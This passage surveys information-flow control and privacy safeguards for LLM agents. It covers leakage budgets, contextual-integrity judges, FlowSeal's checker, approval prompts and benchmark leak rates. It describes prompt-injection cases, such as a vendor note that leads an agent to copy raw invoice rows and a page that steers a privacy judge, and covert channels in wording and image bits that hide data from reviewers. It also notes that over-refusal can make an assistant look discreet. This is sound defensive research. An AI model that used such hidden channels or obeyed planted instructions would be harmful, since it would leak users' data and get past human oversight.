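Alvim and colleagues give an example in which two very different threats have the same measure in bits. A system stores random 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users and reveals one of them, along with the user's name. An attacker who wants the whole database still has almost no chance of guessing it, because the probability rises only from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰. An attacker who wants any one account goes from about a 1 in 1,000 chance to certainty. Both probabilities rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, so both count as 10 bits.

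To distinguish such cases, researchers use a gain function *g*(*w*, *x*), which gives the value to an attacker of choosing action *w* when the secret is *x*. The attacker picks the action with the highest expected gain:

```
V_g = max_w Σ_x P(x) · g(w, x)
```

Alvim and colleagues also measure the difference, rather than the ratio, between the attacker's gains before and after a release. For example, an insurer might save 100,000 by rejecting an applicant who has an illness and lose 2,000 by rejecting a healthy one. If 1% of applicants are ill, rejecting an applicant without knowing the diagnosis loses 980 on average, so the insurer accepts everyone. With the diagnosis, it rejects only those who are ill and gains an average of 1,000 per applicant.

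The figure of 1,000 is a better measure of the stakes than 0.015 bits. But it depends on costs that someone had to supply for the insurer, and those costs reflect the insurer's profit rather than the applicant's loss. Anyone who wanted to limit the harm to the applicant would first have to decide how bad it is for her to lose her insurance, which can't be calculated mathematically.

### Prior knowledge, collusion and the size of the budget

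Disclosing a fact in full reveals log₂(1/V_before) bits, so the amount depends entirely on what the recipient already knew. If Marco had thought his colleague equally likely to be ill or well, the same diagnosis would have revealed 1 bit. If the airline in the flight example considers 20,000 birth dates equally likely, the passenger's date of birth reveals more than 14 bits, which exceeds the 4-bit budget. The placeholder figure of 1.4 bits would be right only if the airline's best guess already had a 38 per cent chance of being correct.

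Xie and Li assume by default that all values are equally likely. When they used more realistic frequencies, the share of releases whose charges were high enough changed by at most 1.2 percentage points. This is reassuring when the recipient is a stranger, but Marco works with Alex and may know more than a stranger would, for example if he has seen the sales team celebrating.

Limits on the type of answer don't depend on such assumptions. Alvim and colleagues show that if a system's leakage is small for every possible prior belief, it is also small for every gain function with values between 0 and 1. This result doesn't cover the insurer, which can lose money and so have a negative gain. They also show that the limit covers related secrets. If Alex's bonus depends on sales, a yes-or-no answer about sales can leak at most 1 bit about the bonus, even if nobody labelled the bonus secret.

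Recipients can also pool what they learn. If Marco and a friend may each ask ten yes-or-no questions, together they have twenty answers. OCELOT therefore counts what all recipients in a task learn against a single budget. In Xie and Li's tests of OCELOT, a single recipient guessed the secret 1.2 per cent of the time, four working together 6.8 per cent and eight 11.9 per cent. Four recipients succeeded 12.4 per cent of the time with CaMeL, and 34 to 72 per cent with the other systems. However, when the budget is shared, Marco's questions can use up what the assistant needs to answer Priya.

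The budget also resets with each task. At 4 bits per task, three tasks could reveal all 10 bits of Priya's growth figure. An operator could keep a running total across tasks until the company publishes its results, but a date of birth stays sensitive for decades, so there is no obvious time to reset its total.

Somebody still has to choose the budget, and *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) recommends basing it on how much risk of inference the user accepts. If Marco has 1 chance in 1,000 of guessing the growth figure and Alex would accept 1 in 100, the budget is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The assistant could then answer three yes-or-no questions.

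In practice, useful answers may need a much larger budget. *Answer-Only Disclosure* describes a system that uses a cloud model to help answer questions about private documents but sends it nothing private except the answer. The median answer used 10 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and two-thirds used at most 16, so a cap of 16 nats kept most of the benefit. But 16 nats is about 23 bits, more than the 20 bits in a random six-digit code, and the paper acknowledges the cap is too loose to protect a short secret.

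With OCELOT, the people who write the rubric make most of these choices. Xie and Li require each rubric to be drafted by an expert, checked against at least 100 realistic tasks, and subjected to at least 20 hours of attempts to break it. Their rubrics cover eight kinds of personal data, such as names, diagnoses and payment details, but not unpublished sales figures. If no rubric fits a task, the system can only black out or delete sensitive text.

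Alex's operator could write a rubric for sales figures and set a budget of 1 bit for messages to Marco. That bit would be enough to tell him whether sales had risen, but also whether a colleague was ill, unless the operator had separately prohibited disclosing that.

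## Letting a model judge whether a disclosure is appropriate

A limit on how many bits can be disclosed doesn't determine whether Marco ought to know a particular fact. Some designers ask a language model to judge that, usually in terms of contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004.

### Contextual integrity

In this theory, people share information in a setting that has norms about where it may go next, and a flow violates privacy when it departs from those norms. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) lists five parameters of a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information moves). A doctor may send a patient's diagnosis to a specialist in confidence, but sending the same diagnosis to the patient's employer is inappropriate.

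In the running example, Priya's email to Alex was one flow, and an answer to Marco would be another:

| Parameter | Priya's preview | An answer to Marco |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Priya | Alex, through the assistant |
| Recipient | Alex | Marco |
| Subject | The company | The company |
| Type of information | Unpublished sales figures | Whether the quarter went well |
| Transmission principle | In confidence until publication | Ordinary talk between colleagues |

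Two of Alex's colleagues could reasonably disagree about the last column. One might argue that Priya's confidence covers everything Alex learned from the preview, including whether the quarter was good. The other might reply that people in the company talk about sales all the time, and that only the figures have to wait for the announcement. They agree about the sender, recipient and subject. Filling in the parameters shows that they disagree about whether a hint is the same type of information as a figure and how far Priya's terms extend, but it doesn't settle either question.

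Users may also weigh the parameters differently from designers. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* cites a study by Tran and colleagues of 300 ChatGPT users, whose judgments depended more on safeguards such as anonymisation than on whether the recipient was trustworthy. It also cites Shvartzshnaider and Duddu's objection that research on language models often treats the theory as a checklist, when the norms should come from the practices of real communities. The objection matters for Alex's operator because the relevant community is one company, and its habits are not in the public text a model is trained on.

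### Prompting and training

The simplest way to apply the theory is to tell the assistant to think about norms before it acts. PrivacyLens, a benchmark for privacy in agents, includes a system prompt that does this. PrivacyChecker, one of the systems that Xie and Li compared with OCELOT, prompts a model to identify each flow in the agent's work and advise whether to allow it.

Researchers have also trained models to make these judgments. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a model to reason about the norms. *It Takes Two* (2026) presents another method, SelfCI, and tests it on CIMemories, a benchmark in which an assistant remembers facts about a user while it does tasks such as applying for a loan. Each fact is labelled as appropriate or inappropriate to share for each task. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured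 Memory* (2026) cites violation rates of up to 69 per cent for frontier models on this benchmark. Without this training, a model with 4 billion parameters had wrongly disclosed about 26 per cent of the facts at least once after 48 tasks. Reinforcement learning reduced this to about 21 per cent, and SelfCI kept it below 5 per cent.

Other training can undo such gains. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned to be helpful may start disclosing private details from memory unprompted, such as mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application. An operator who relies on a model to judge which disclosures are appropriate therefore has to retest that judgment after every update.

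### How often assistants disclose too much

In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 agents on 936 office tasks with no attacker. In one task, someone in human resources asks the agent to update a hiring manager about a candidate. An agent based on GPT-6 Astra included a sensitive background check that the manager didn't need.

Each task has a contract that lists protected facts, public facts and the people who must not receive the protected ones. To choose the protected facts, the researchers had a model play three people: one who wants to share as little as possible, one who will share what a task needs, and one who rarely minds sharing. They marked a fact as protected only if all three judged its disclosure inappropriate. The public facts had to be enough to complete the task. A model also checked each contract against the text of a privacy law or regulation. The agents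 saw neither the contract nor the law.

The table shows six of the 12 agents. Each combines a model with a framework, the software that runs it and its tools:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
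| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

Agents that completed almost the same share of tasks had leak rates that differed by more than 60 percentage points. Changing only the framework changed Claude Opus 5's leak rate by 11 points. On average, the agents leaked 17.1 per cent of the protected credit card details and 29.4 per cent of the social security numbers, but 76.5 per cent of the booking details and 84.7 per cent of the personal preferences. They protected data that looks sensitive in any setting better than data whose sensitivity depends on the setting, which is the kind contextual integrity is supposed to help with.

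These rates don't estimate how often agents leak in everyday use. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked. They also reworded the requests to invite oversharing, for example by asking for a briefing that makes sense on its own. The rule that all three imaginary people must agree removes contested cases such as Marco's question. The benchmark therefore shows that agents often break fairly clear norms, but gives little evidence of how they handle unclear ones.

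In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested 15 agents on 117 scenarios, each listing items that the agent's message must include and items it must leave out. On average, the agents included everything required in 68.8 per cent of scenarios and leaked something in 67.9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 included everything required in 81.2 per cent and leaked something in 13.7 per cent, while the figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 96.6 and 98.3 per cent. Goel and Gurevych generated the scenarios by searching for ones that caused leaks, and they advise reading the results as a ranking of agents.

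They also corrected for refusals. One model leaked in only 18.8 per cent of scenarios but refused to act in 41.9 per cent. Among the scenarios that it attempted, it leaked in

```
18.8 / (100 − 41.9)  ≈  32.4 per cent
```

Without the correction, an unhelpful assistant can appear discreet. Three lightweight interventions reduced leakage in attempted scenarios by 33 to 36 percentage points and made the messages more complete, so at least some of the leakage was easy to prevent.

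Benchmarks also differ in the norm they apply. *MuPPET* (2026), which tests assistants in group conversations, counts any disclosure of private information about the user as a leak, because the user has stated no preferences about sharing. An assistant could therefore follow the norm of one benchmark and fail another.

### A separate checker in FlowSeal

The agents in these tests judged their own messages. FlowSeal, the system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, gives the job to a separate model call. It uses a lattice with three levels:

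```
external destinations  ⊑  agent  ⊑  protected records
```

Once the agent has read a protected record, nothing it writes may flow to an external destination by default. (The paper's definitions give the agent's context the middle label in one place and, through the join, the top label in another. The check comes out the same either way.) Ordinary code then intercepts every tool call that writes or shares something:

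1. If the owner of the data has marked the recipient as trusted, the code allows the call. If the owner has marked the recipient as untrusted, it refuses.
2. For anyone else, it collects the relevant protected records that the recipient has no permission to receive. If there are none, it allows the call.
3. Otherwise it gives those records and the proposed text to the checker, a separate model call that answers "SAFE" or "BLOCKED".
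4. After "BLOCKED", the agent can rewrite the text or ask the owner for consent.

The checker is instructed to block any text that reveals, confirms, denies, paraphrases or summarises a protected record. It doesn't receive the conversation. It gives no reasons for its decisions, because an explanation could repeat the secret.

The paper proves that no text derived from a protected record reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly answers "SAFE". The proof relies on every write passing through the code. It shows that an agent can't bypass the checker, but the checker's reliability has to be tested by experiment. The system also depends on somebody registering the records, and in one test it released a health detail that nobody had registered.

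With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent's model, FlowSeal leaked between 0 and 3.3 per cent of the protected items, depending on the test, and completed 72.4 per cent of harmless tasks. An agent with only the PrivacyLens prompt leaked between 14 and 90 per cent and completed 56.8 per cent. The researchers also replaced the checker with fixed answers, which shows what it contributes on one of the tests:

| Checker | Protected items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
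|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always answers "BLOCKED" | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always answers "SAFE" | 24.9% | 79.4% |

A checker that blocks everything shouldn't leak more than one that sometimes allows a message, so differences of about a percentage point are probably noise. The larger differences show that the model recovered most of the useful messages and prevented almost all the leaks.

However, the harmless tasks didn't require any protected information. In a separate test, the recipient had a legitimate reason to ask for protected records and the owner was willing to consent. FlowSeal delivered 32.7 per cent of the items, compared with 61 to 86 per cent for four other defences, mainly because its agent asked for consent less often. FlowSeal is good at recognising messages that need no release, but much worse at carrying out a release that the owner wants. Its checker decides only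 whether a text derives from a record, and leaves the judgment about norms to the owner.

### The verdict as a release

A judge that reads the secret can leak it through its verdict, because Marco can see whether a message arrives. Suppose Marco is worried about his bonus, and a model call drafts the reply "I expect it will be fine" without having read Priya's email. The draft is the same whether the quarter was good or bad, so sending it would satisfy noninterference. A judge that has read the figures might block the reply after a good quarter, because it follows from the figures, and allow it after a bad quarter, because nothing in the figures supports it. The check would then create a leak, because Marco would receive the reassurance only when sales had fallen.

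FlowSeal's rule against denying a record would prevent this if the checker applied it consistently. One verdict reveals at most 1 bit, by the counting argument for yes-or-no answers. But a blocked agent can rewrite its message and try again, so a single task can involve many verdicts, as in CaMeL's retry loop. FlowSeal's agents made an average of 57 model calls per run, compared with 47 without a defence, largely because of these retries.

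A model can sometimes judge whether a disclosure is appropriate without seeing the secret. The five parameters include the type of information but not its value, so an operator can ask a model whether Marco may be told whether sales rose, without showing it the figures. The model's verdict then can't depend on the figures. If the model approves the disclosure, ordinary code can compute the yes or no with the narrow function described earlier. This approach fails when the type itself is revealing. For example, something has to read Alex's calendar to decide whether his appointment on Tuesday counts as medical information.

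### Text that steers the judge

A judge of norms also needs information about who is asking and on what terms, and much of it comes from text that other people wrote. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* reports a live test in which an agent was about to put a man's mental health diagnosis on a page shared with his former wife. The page described this as coordinating treatment, and PrivacyChecker accepted the description and advised allowing the disclosure. Whoever wrote the page had therefore supplied the transmission principle that the judge used to approve the release, which is the kind of influence that robust declassification rules out.

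In the same set of live tests, PrivacyChecker let 34.7 per cent of the protected items through and FlowSeal let none through. FlowSeal's checker doesn't read the conversation. This isolation reduces an outsider's influence but doesn't remove it, because the proposed text can still include words the outsider wrote. The paper leaves prompt injection out of its threat model. Isolation also suits FlowSeal because its checker determines whether a text derives from a record, which doesn't depend on who asked for the text, whereas the appropriateness of sending it often does.

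An operator can reduce the damage from a steered judge by restricting what it may approve. When a model approves blocked calls in APPA, for example, Kravchenko and colleagues guarantee that even an attacker who controls everything the agent's model reads can't obtain an approval outside the limits the operator registered. Within those limits, a misled judge can still approve an inappropriate message to Marco.

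### Verdicts on single messages

Even a judge that was always right about whether a disclosure is appropriate would not establish noninterference. In the earlier example, the assistant chooses between fixed replies according to the figures, and the judge can correctly find each reply appropriate on its own. The leak comes from the difference between the replies. To detect it, the judge would also need the replies the assistant would have written if the figures had been different. The theorem that Garby and colleagues prove for LLMbda covers such differences because it applies to a program and all its possible inputs.

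Messages that are appropriate individually can also reveal a secret together. Xie and Li raise this objection to filters based on contextual integrity, which they say keep no record of earlier releases.

### What the formal properties leave out

Someone who favours model judges can reply that Alex wants Marco to get a helpful answer that Priya wouldn't object to, and that neither noninterference nor the other formal properties express this. Delimited release allows any escape hatch the operator declares, and a program that always publishes every secret satisfies robust declassification. Somebody has to decide which disclosures are acceptable before using any of these properties, and that decision is already a judgment about norms.

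The evaluations support this reply. The agents in *AgentCIScope* overshared during ordinary work with no attacker, so a rule about who may influence a release wouldn't have helped. Unlike a list of narrow functions, a model can also respond to a question that nobody foresaw.

The reply is right about what users want, but that doesn't show that the model's verdict should be the release rule. "Whatever the judge finds appropriate" has the same defect as "a helpful reply to Marco", because only the model determines what the rule permits. By contrast, the two colleagues who disagreed about Marco's question could write down the rule they settled on and apply it next quarter.

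### Judges that can object but not approve

Some designs use a model's judgment only to restrict releases. *Agent libOS* has an optional classifier, off by default, whose findings can stop an automatic approval or send a request to a person. The classifier can't approve a request or permanently refuse one, because fixed rules and people make those decisions. A trial mode records what the classifier would have done without acting on it, so an operator can count its mistakes before relying on it.

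Let *R* be the set of messages that the fixed rules permit and *J* the set that the judge accepts. The two ways of using a judge are then:

```
judge may approve:      released = R ∪ J
judge may only object:  released = R ∩ J
```

FlowSeal takes the first approach for recipients that the owner hasn't classified. If its checker wrongly accepts a message, the message goes out even though the labels forbid it. The judge that Štorek and colleagues combined with GIF can also allow an action. In the second approach, the judge can only remove messages from *R*, so the rules' limits on recipients, wording and total cost still hold if the judge is wrong. Similarly, OCELOT and *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* let a model propose a release, but only ordinary code can authorise it.

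However, such a judge can't correct rules that are too strict. Under the join rule, *R* contains no message to Marco, and a judge that can only remove messages can't add one. FlowSeal completed no harmless tasks when its checker always answered "BLOCKED", which is roughly what would happen if the checker could no longer approve messages and nothing replaced it. An operator who wants a judge that only objects therefore needs rules that already permit useful messages, such as narrow functions or fixed replies.

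A judge's objection can leak information even if the rules permit only one fixed message to Marco. If a judge that has read the sales figures objects to the message after good quarters, Marco can infer that sales rose when he doesn't receive it. The operator can avoid this by keeping the figures from the judge, but then the judge can't recognise a paraphrase of them.

If the judge sends doubtful messages to Alex instead of blocking them, a false alarm means that Alex has to answer a question and Marco has to wait. Alex can correct the judge's mistakes if there are few enough questions to read each one.

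## Asking a person to approve the release

Many of the systems described so far can stop and ask a person when a message breaks the rules. A sceptic could conclude that flow control achieves little, because Alex still has to judge the messages it flags. Designers of military computer systems faced the same problem long before assistants existed.

### Downgraders and hidden images

Because labels only rise, somebody must be able to lower a report's label after its author removes the secret part. Myers and Liskov, in *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*, explain that earlier systems left this to a "trusted subject", a program with the authority of someone everyone trusts. The security model's rules did not cover what this program did. Rushby's downgrader has the same role. Often a person also had to look at the material before its label changed.

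Kurak and McHugh (1992), in *A cautionary note on image downgrading*, showed that this check can fail for pictures, because a reviewer can't see data that a program has hidden in an image. *The information hiding homepage* demonstrates one way to hide it. A computer stores the brightness of each grey pixel as eight bits, and the last few hardly affect what people see. A program can therefore replace them with the first few bits of a pixel from a secret image. With three bits, it works like this:

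```
pixel to release    10110101   (brightness 181)
secret pixel        11001001   (brightness 201)
pixel sent          10110110   (brightness 182)
```

Replacing the last three bits of a pixel with secret bits changes its brightness by one step in this example, and by at most seven steps out of 255 in any other. The recipient moves those three bits to the front and gets 11000000, or 192, which is close to the secret pixel. A picture with a million pixels can carry three million secret bits this way. A more careful reviewer would not help, because the two pictures look almost the same on the screen.

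### What a reader of text can check

Alex can check more than the image reviewer could. If the assistant's reply to Marco contains the growth figure, Alex will see it. Alex can also check the recipient and, if the system lists them, the sources.

Text can still carry hidden information in its wording. If a message has ten places where the assistant can choose between two equally good words, such as "Hi" and "Hello", it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, enough to encode any of the 1,000 possible growth figures. Alex would see only a polite note telling Marco to wait. Marco would need to know the code, so this is mainly a risk if somebody has planted instructions or tampered with the model. Tone can leak information without a code. If the assistant would have written a cooler reply after a bad quarter, a warm reply suggests to Marco that the quarter was good, and Alex can't spot the difference because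 Alex sees only the warm reply.

The assistant's choice of one fixed reply or published report over another can also depend on a secret, but the screen doesn't show Alex why the assistant made that choice.

Other leaks build up over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An instruction planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so a person who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

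The narrow function described earlier is the surest protection against information hidden in the reply's wording, because the model that writes the reply never reads the figures. Alex then only has to decide whether Marco may know that sales rose, without searching the text for clues.

### Whose approval counts

Alex may not have the right to release a secret, even if Alex understands exactly what the message reveals. Myers and Liskov designed their decentralized label model for people who share data without fully trusting one another. Each label contains one or more policies, each naming an owner and the readers that owner permits. A person may read the data only if every owner's policy allows it. When a program combines data, the result keeps all the policies of its sources.

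A reply based on Priya's and Marco's emails would have the label *L₁*. To send it to Marco, the assistant needs a label such as *L₂*, in which both owners permit him to read it:

```
L₁ = { Priya: Alex, Priya;          Marco: Alex, Marco }
L₂ = { Priya: Alex, Priya, Marco;   Marco: Alex, Marco }
```

A program may relax only the policies of people who have given it their authority. Myers and Liskov write the rule as

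```
L₁ may become L₂  if  L₁ ⊑ L₂ ⊔ L_A
```

where *L_A* contains a policy for each of those people that permits no readers at all. Adding these strict policies to the right side means that the comparison can't fail because of a restriction owned by someone who has agreed to the release. It can still fail because of anyone else's.

If only Alex approves, *L_A* is {Alex: nobody}. This has no effect on Priya's policy, which still excludes Marco in *L₁* and admits him in *L₂*, so the rule forbids the change. If Priya approves, *L_A* is {Priya: nobody} and the change is allowed. Alex's consent therefore can't replace Priya's unless she has authorised him to act for her, which the model can also represent.

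In Myers and Liskov's decentralized model, an owner doesn't have to inspect every release. *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (1997) describes a medical study in which patients give their authority to a program that removes identifying details from their records. The program can then release the shortened records to the researchers. Priya could similarly give her authority only to the function that computes whether sales rose. She would have to trust that function but not the whole assistant.

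Somebody also has to decide who owns the data. The unpublished sales figures probably belong to the company, so the finance department might be a better owner than Priya. In that case, her approval wouldn't be enough either.

#### Dialogs that ask only the user

Current agents usually ask their user for approval. Under Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a channel, the agent would ask Alex, not Priya, to approve a post that reveals Priya's figures. Asking Priya would be difficult because the policy's labels are plain sets of readers. The combined set for Alex's inbox is {Alex}, which doesn't show that Priya's email excluded Marco. Myers and Liskov kept a separate reader set for each owner because merging the sets loses this information.

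A practical argument for asking only Alex is that Alex can already forward Priya's email by hand, so an assistant that asks first gives Alex no new power over her data. However, people who forward an email know that they are doing it, while someone who approves a summary of the whole inbox may not notice that one sentence came from Priya.

Asking Priya has drawbacks too. She may be away, and the request could reveal to her that Marco has been asking about the quarter. Marco wrote that question to Alex, so under the model, the assistant would need Marco's permission to show it to Priya. The assistant could avoid this by asking her a general question that doesn't mention him.

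### Counting the approvals

Even if a person has to make the final judgment, the number of judgments the system asks for matters. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) propose measuring this in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. Many agents ask for approval before every action that could do damage. For instance, GitHub Copilot Chat in the Visual Studio Code editor runs read-only tools without asking, but asks before running others. An agent that tracks labels can skip the request whenever a call complies with the policy.

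Let τᵢ be the sequence of tool calls that an agent makes on task *i*, and let *v*(τᵢ) be the number of those calls that fail the policy check. Kolluri and colleagues define two measures over *n* tasks:

```
HITL load = Σ v(τ_i), summed over the completed tasks

TCR@k     = (number of tasks completed with v(τ_i) ≤ k) / n
```

HITL stands for "human in the loop", and TCR for "task completion rate". Suppose an agent attempts three tasks. It completes the first without failing a check, completes the second after two failed checks, and never finishes the third. Its HITL load is 2. Its TCR@0 is one-third, because it completed only one task without help, and its TCR@2 is two-thirds.

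TCR@∞ allows any number of approvals. Kolluri and colleagues point out that earlier papers compared protected agents' TCR@0, which allows no approvals, with unprotected agents' TCR@∞. This comparison made flow control look worse than it was, because the unprotected agents would have needed many approvals to work safely.

#### How Prudentia plans ahead

Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES, the planner that hides untrusted data in variables. FIDES plans without access to the policies, so it may open a variable unnecessarily and then need approval for its next call. Prudentia reads each tool's policy in the tool's description and tracks its own label. Before opening a variable, it must explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it plans to make afterwards.

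It can then ask the user to endorse the contents, or open the variable without asking. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a list of ten things to do, each of which needs a call that the policy permits only from a trusted context:

| What the agent does | Questions for the user | Completed within a limit of one question? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the user to endorse the email, then reads it | 1 | Yes |
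| Reads the email without endorsement | 10 | No |

Endorsement keeps the context trusted, so all ten calls can go ahead. Without it, the email makes the context untrusted, and each call needs its own approval.

Endorsement isn't always the better choice. In one test run, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a link for resetting a password. Prudentia opened the calendar entries and the email without endorsement, because it only had to show the results to the user. It finished without asking the user anything, and a request for endorsement would have interrupted them for no benefit.

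If an attacker has slipped an eleventh item into the email, a user who endorses the whole list has one chance to notice it among the others, while a user who approves each call separately sees a prompt about that item alone, but only after ten other prompts. HITL load counts an endorsement and a single approval as one question each, even though endorsing a long email takes more care.

#### Results

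Kolluri and colleagues tested four agents on AgentDojo, running each experiment five times. The basic agent asks about every consequential call, and the basic agent with labels asks only when a call fails the policy check. The table shows the average HITL load, with TCR@0 in brackets:

| Agent | GPT-4o | o3-mini | o4-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 59.4 (28.0%) | 48.2 (24.3%) | 48.6 (32.8%) | 52.0 (35.1%) |
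| Basic with labels | 39.4 (38.4%) | 32.4 (35.5%) | 34.6 (42.5%) | 40.4 (43.4%) |
| FIDES | 7.8 (50.3%) | 18.8 (50.1%) | 36.8 (53.2%) | 41.3 (57.1%) |
| Prudentia | 23.8 (42.5%) | 16.4 (59.1%) | 19.2 (59.4%) | 7.3 (72.7%) |

Adding labels to the basic agent cut the number of questions by between a fifth and a third without changing the number of tasks completed. With GPT-5, Prudentia cut the number further, from 52 to about 7. It completed 80 per cent of the 97 tasks when it could ask without limit, so it asked about once for every eleven tasks completed, compared with about three times for every four tasks completed by the basic agent.

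With GPT-4o, FIDES needed fewer approvals than Prudentia and completed more tasks without any approvals. Planning around a policy seems to depend on a capable model. When approvals were unlimited, FIDES completed only 56 per cent of the tasks with GPT-4o, compared with 72 per cent for the basic agent. HITL load excludes failed tasks, so an agent that fails more tasks can have a lower load for that reason alone.

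Kolluri and colleagues also used WASP, a benchmark in which an agent works on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites that contain planted instructions. The user asks the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither task depends on untrusted text. Prudentia completed 50 to 85 per cent of the tasks, depending on the model and the site, without asking for approval or following any planted instruction. The basic agent needed an average of 1 to 3.7 approvals per task, and planted instructions diverted it in 15 to 61 per cent of cases.

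No people took part in these experiments. Kolluri and colleagues counted the calls that would have needed approval. They assumed that a user would approve the calls that led to a completed task, and would notice and stop any that came from an attack. The figures therefore measure how often the agents would interrupt a user, but not how well the user would decide.

### Why Prudentia doesn't ask for declassification

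Prudentia can ask a user to endorse an email but not to declassify one. Kolluri and colleagues considered adding declassification but decided against it, because whether a release is appropriate often depends on the situation. They thought approving individual calls would account for the situation better than a general permission would.

To endorse the list of ten things to do, Alex has to decide whether the email is genuine, and the answer is the same for all ten calls. To declassify Priya's email, Alex would have to decide who may learn its contents. The answer may be yes for the finance director and no for Marco, so one decision can't cover both. Most of the questions avoided in the AgentDojo experiment are therefore about trust, and an assistant whose main problem is releasing secrets may avoid fewer.

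Endorsement can also accidentally remove a question about release, because the policies in these experiments, like Microsoft's, let the agent send data to anyone from a trusted context. If Alex endorses Priya's email because it is obviously genuine, the assistant may then send her figures to Marco without asking. Alex confirmed only that the email is not a trap, but the system treats this as permission to release its contents.

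### How carefully people review prompts

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested the assumption that people stop calls an agent shouldn't make. In the preregistered study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent for a day of 18 actions. Participants had asked for eleven of them, and the other seven went beyond those requests, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

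One group decided on every action. A second group saw only the actions that a model had not already allowed. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or sending information.

| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
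| A model first, then the user | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

The second group is the most relevant to flow control. The model allowed eight of the requested actions by itself, so seven of the ten remaining prompts were about actions nobody had requested. People still approved almost half of those seven. Removing the harmless prompts did not make them noticeably more careful with the rest.

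The group that set its own rules approved the most unrequested actions, two-thirds of those it was prompted about. These participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until a prompt appeared. Their approval rate is harder to interpret because people who had chosen "never" for a category didn't see its prompts, and Yan assigned some late recruits only to this group. After correction for multiple comparisons, this group blocked reliably fewer unrequested actions than the first group, but its difference from the second group was not reliable.

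Some of these approvals may have been deliberate. Most participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome even if they hadn't asked for it. The participants also had no real money or messages at stake. The first group spent about 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or 8 seconds each, and a session that short can't show what happens after hundreds of prompts.

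Reports from people who use agents at work suggest that review gets worse over time. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. A system that learns from past approvals could therefore treat approvals given out of fatigue as evidence of trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users switch on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. These reports concern files rather than disclosures, and they can't show how often review succeeds because people don't report problems they prevented.

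### What the approver sees

Better approval prompts might help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares what current agents show users. Some ask only whether to allow the action. Most show the raw command on a single line, which a programmer may understand but other people usually won't. A few add an explanation of the risk, and some coding agents show every change to a file. Even a short command can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

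Hossain and colleagues tested how much the display matters. They asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| Display | Violations approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
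| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

For the request to send `report.csv`, the last display shows a statement that the agent built the file from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The user's original instruction appears above the statement, and the display links to the steps that support it. The display doesn't indicate whether the action is a violation.

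People approved far fewer violations when they had more information. The effect of arranging the same information better is less certain. After adjustment, the last display reduced approvals of violations by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95 per cent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either display. The volunteers also knew they were reviewing requests, and half of those requests were bad. At work, where almost every request is harmless, people may pay less attention.

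A display of this kind needs reliable records of where data came from, which labels can supply. Microsoft suggests that a dialog could show the origin of untrusted data, what the agent is about to share more widely, and with whom. In its sample policy, the prompt shows only that sending the message would declassify it to certain users, listed by user ID. In Microsoft's example labels, these IDs are 32 hexadecimal digits, so an application would have to replace them with names before Alex could recognise Marco.

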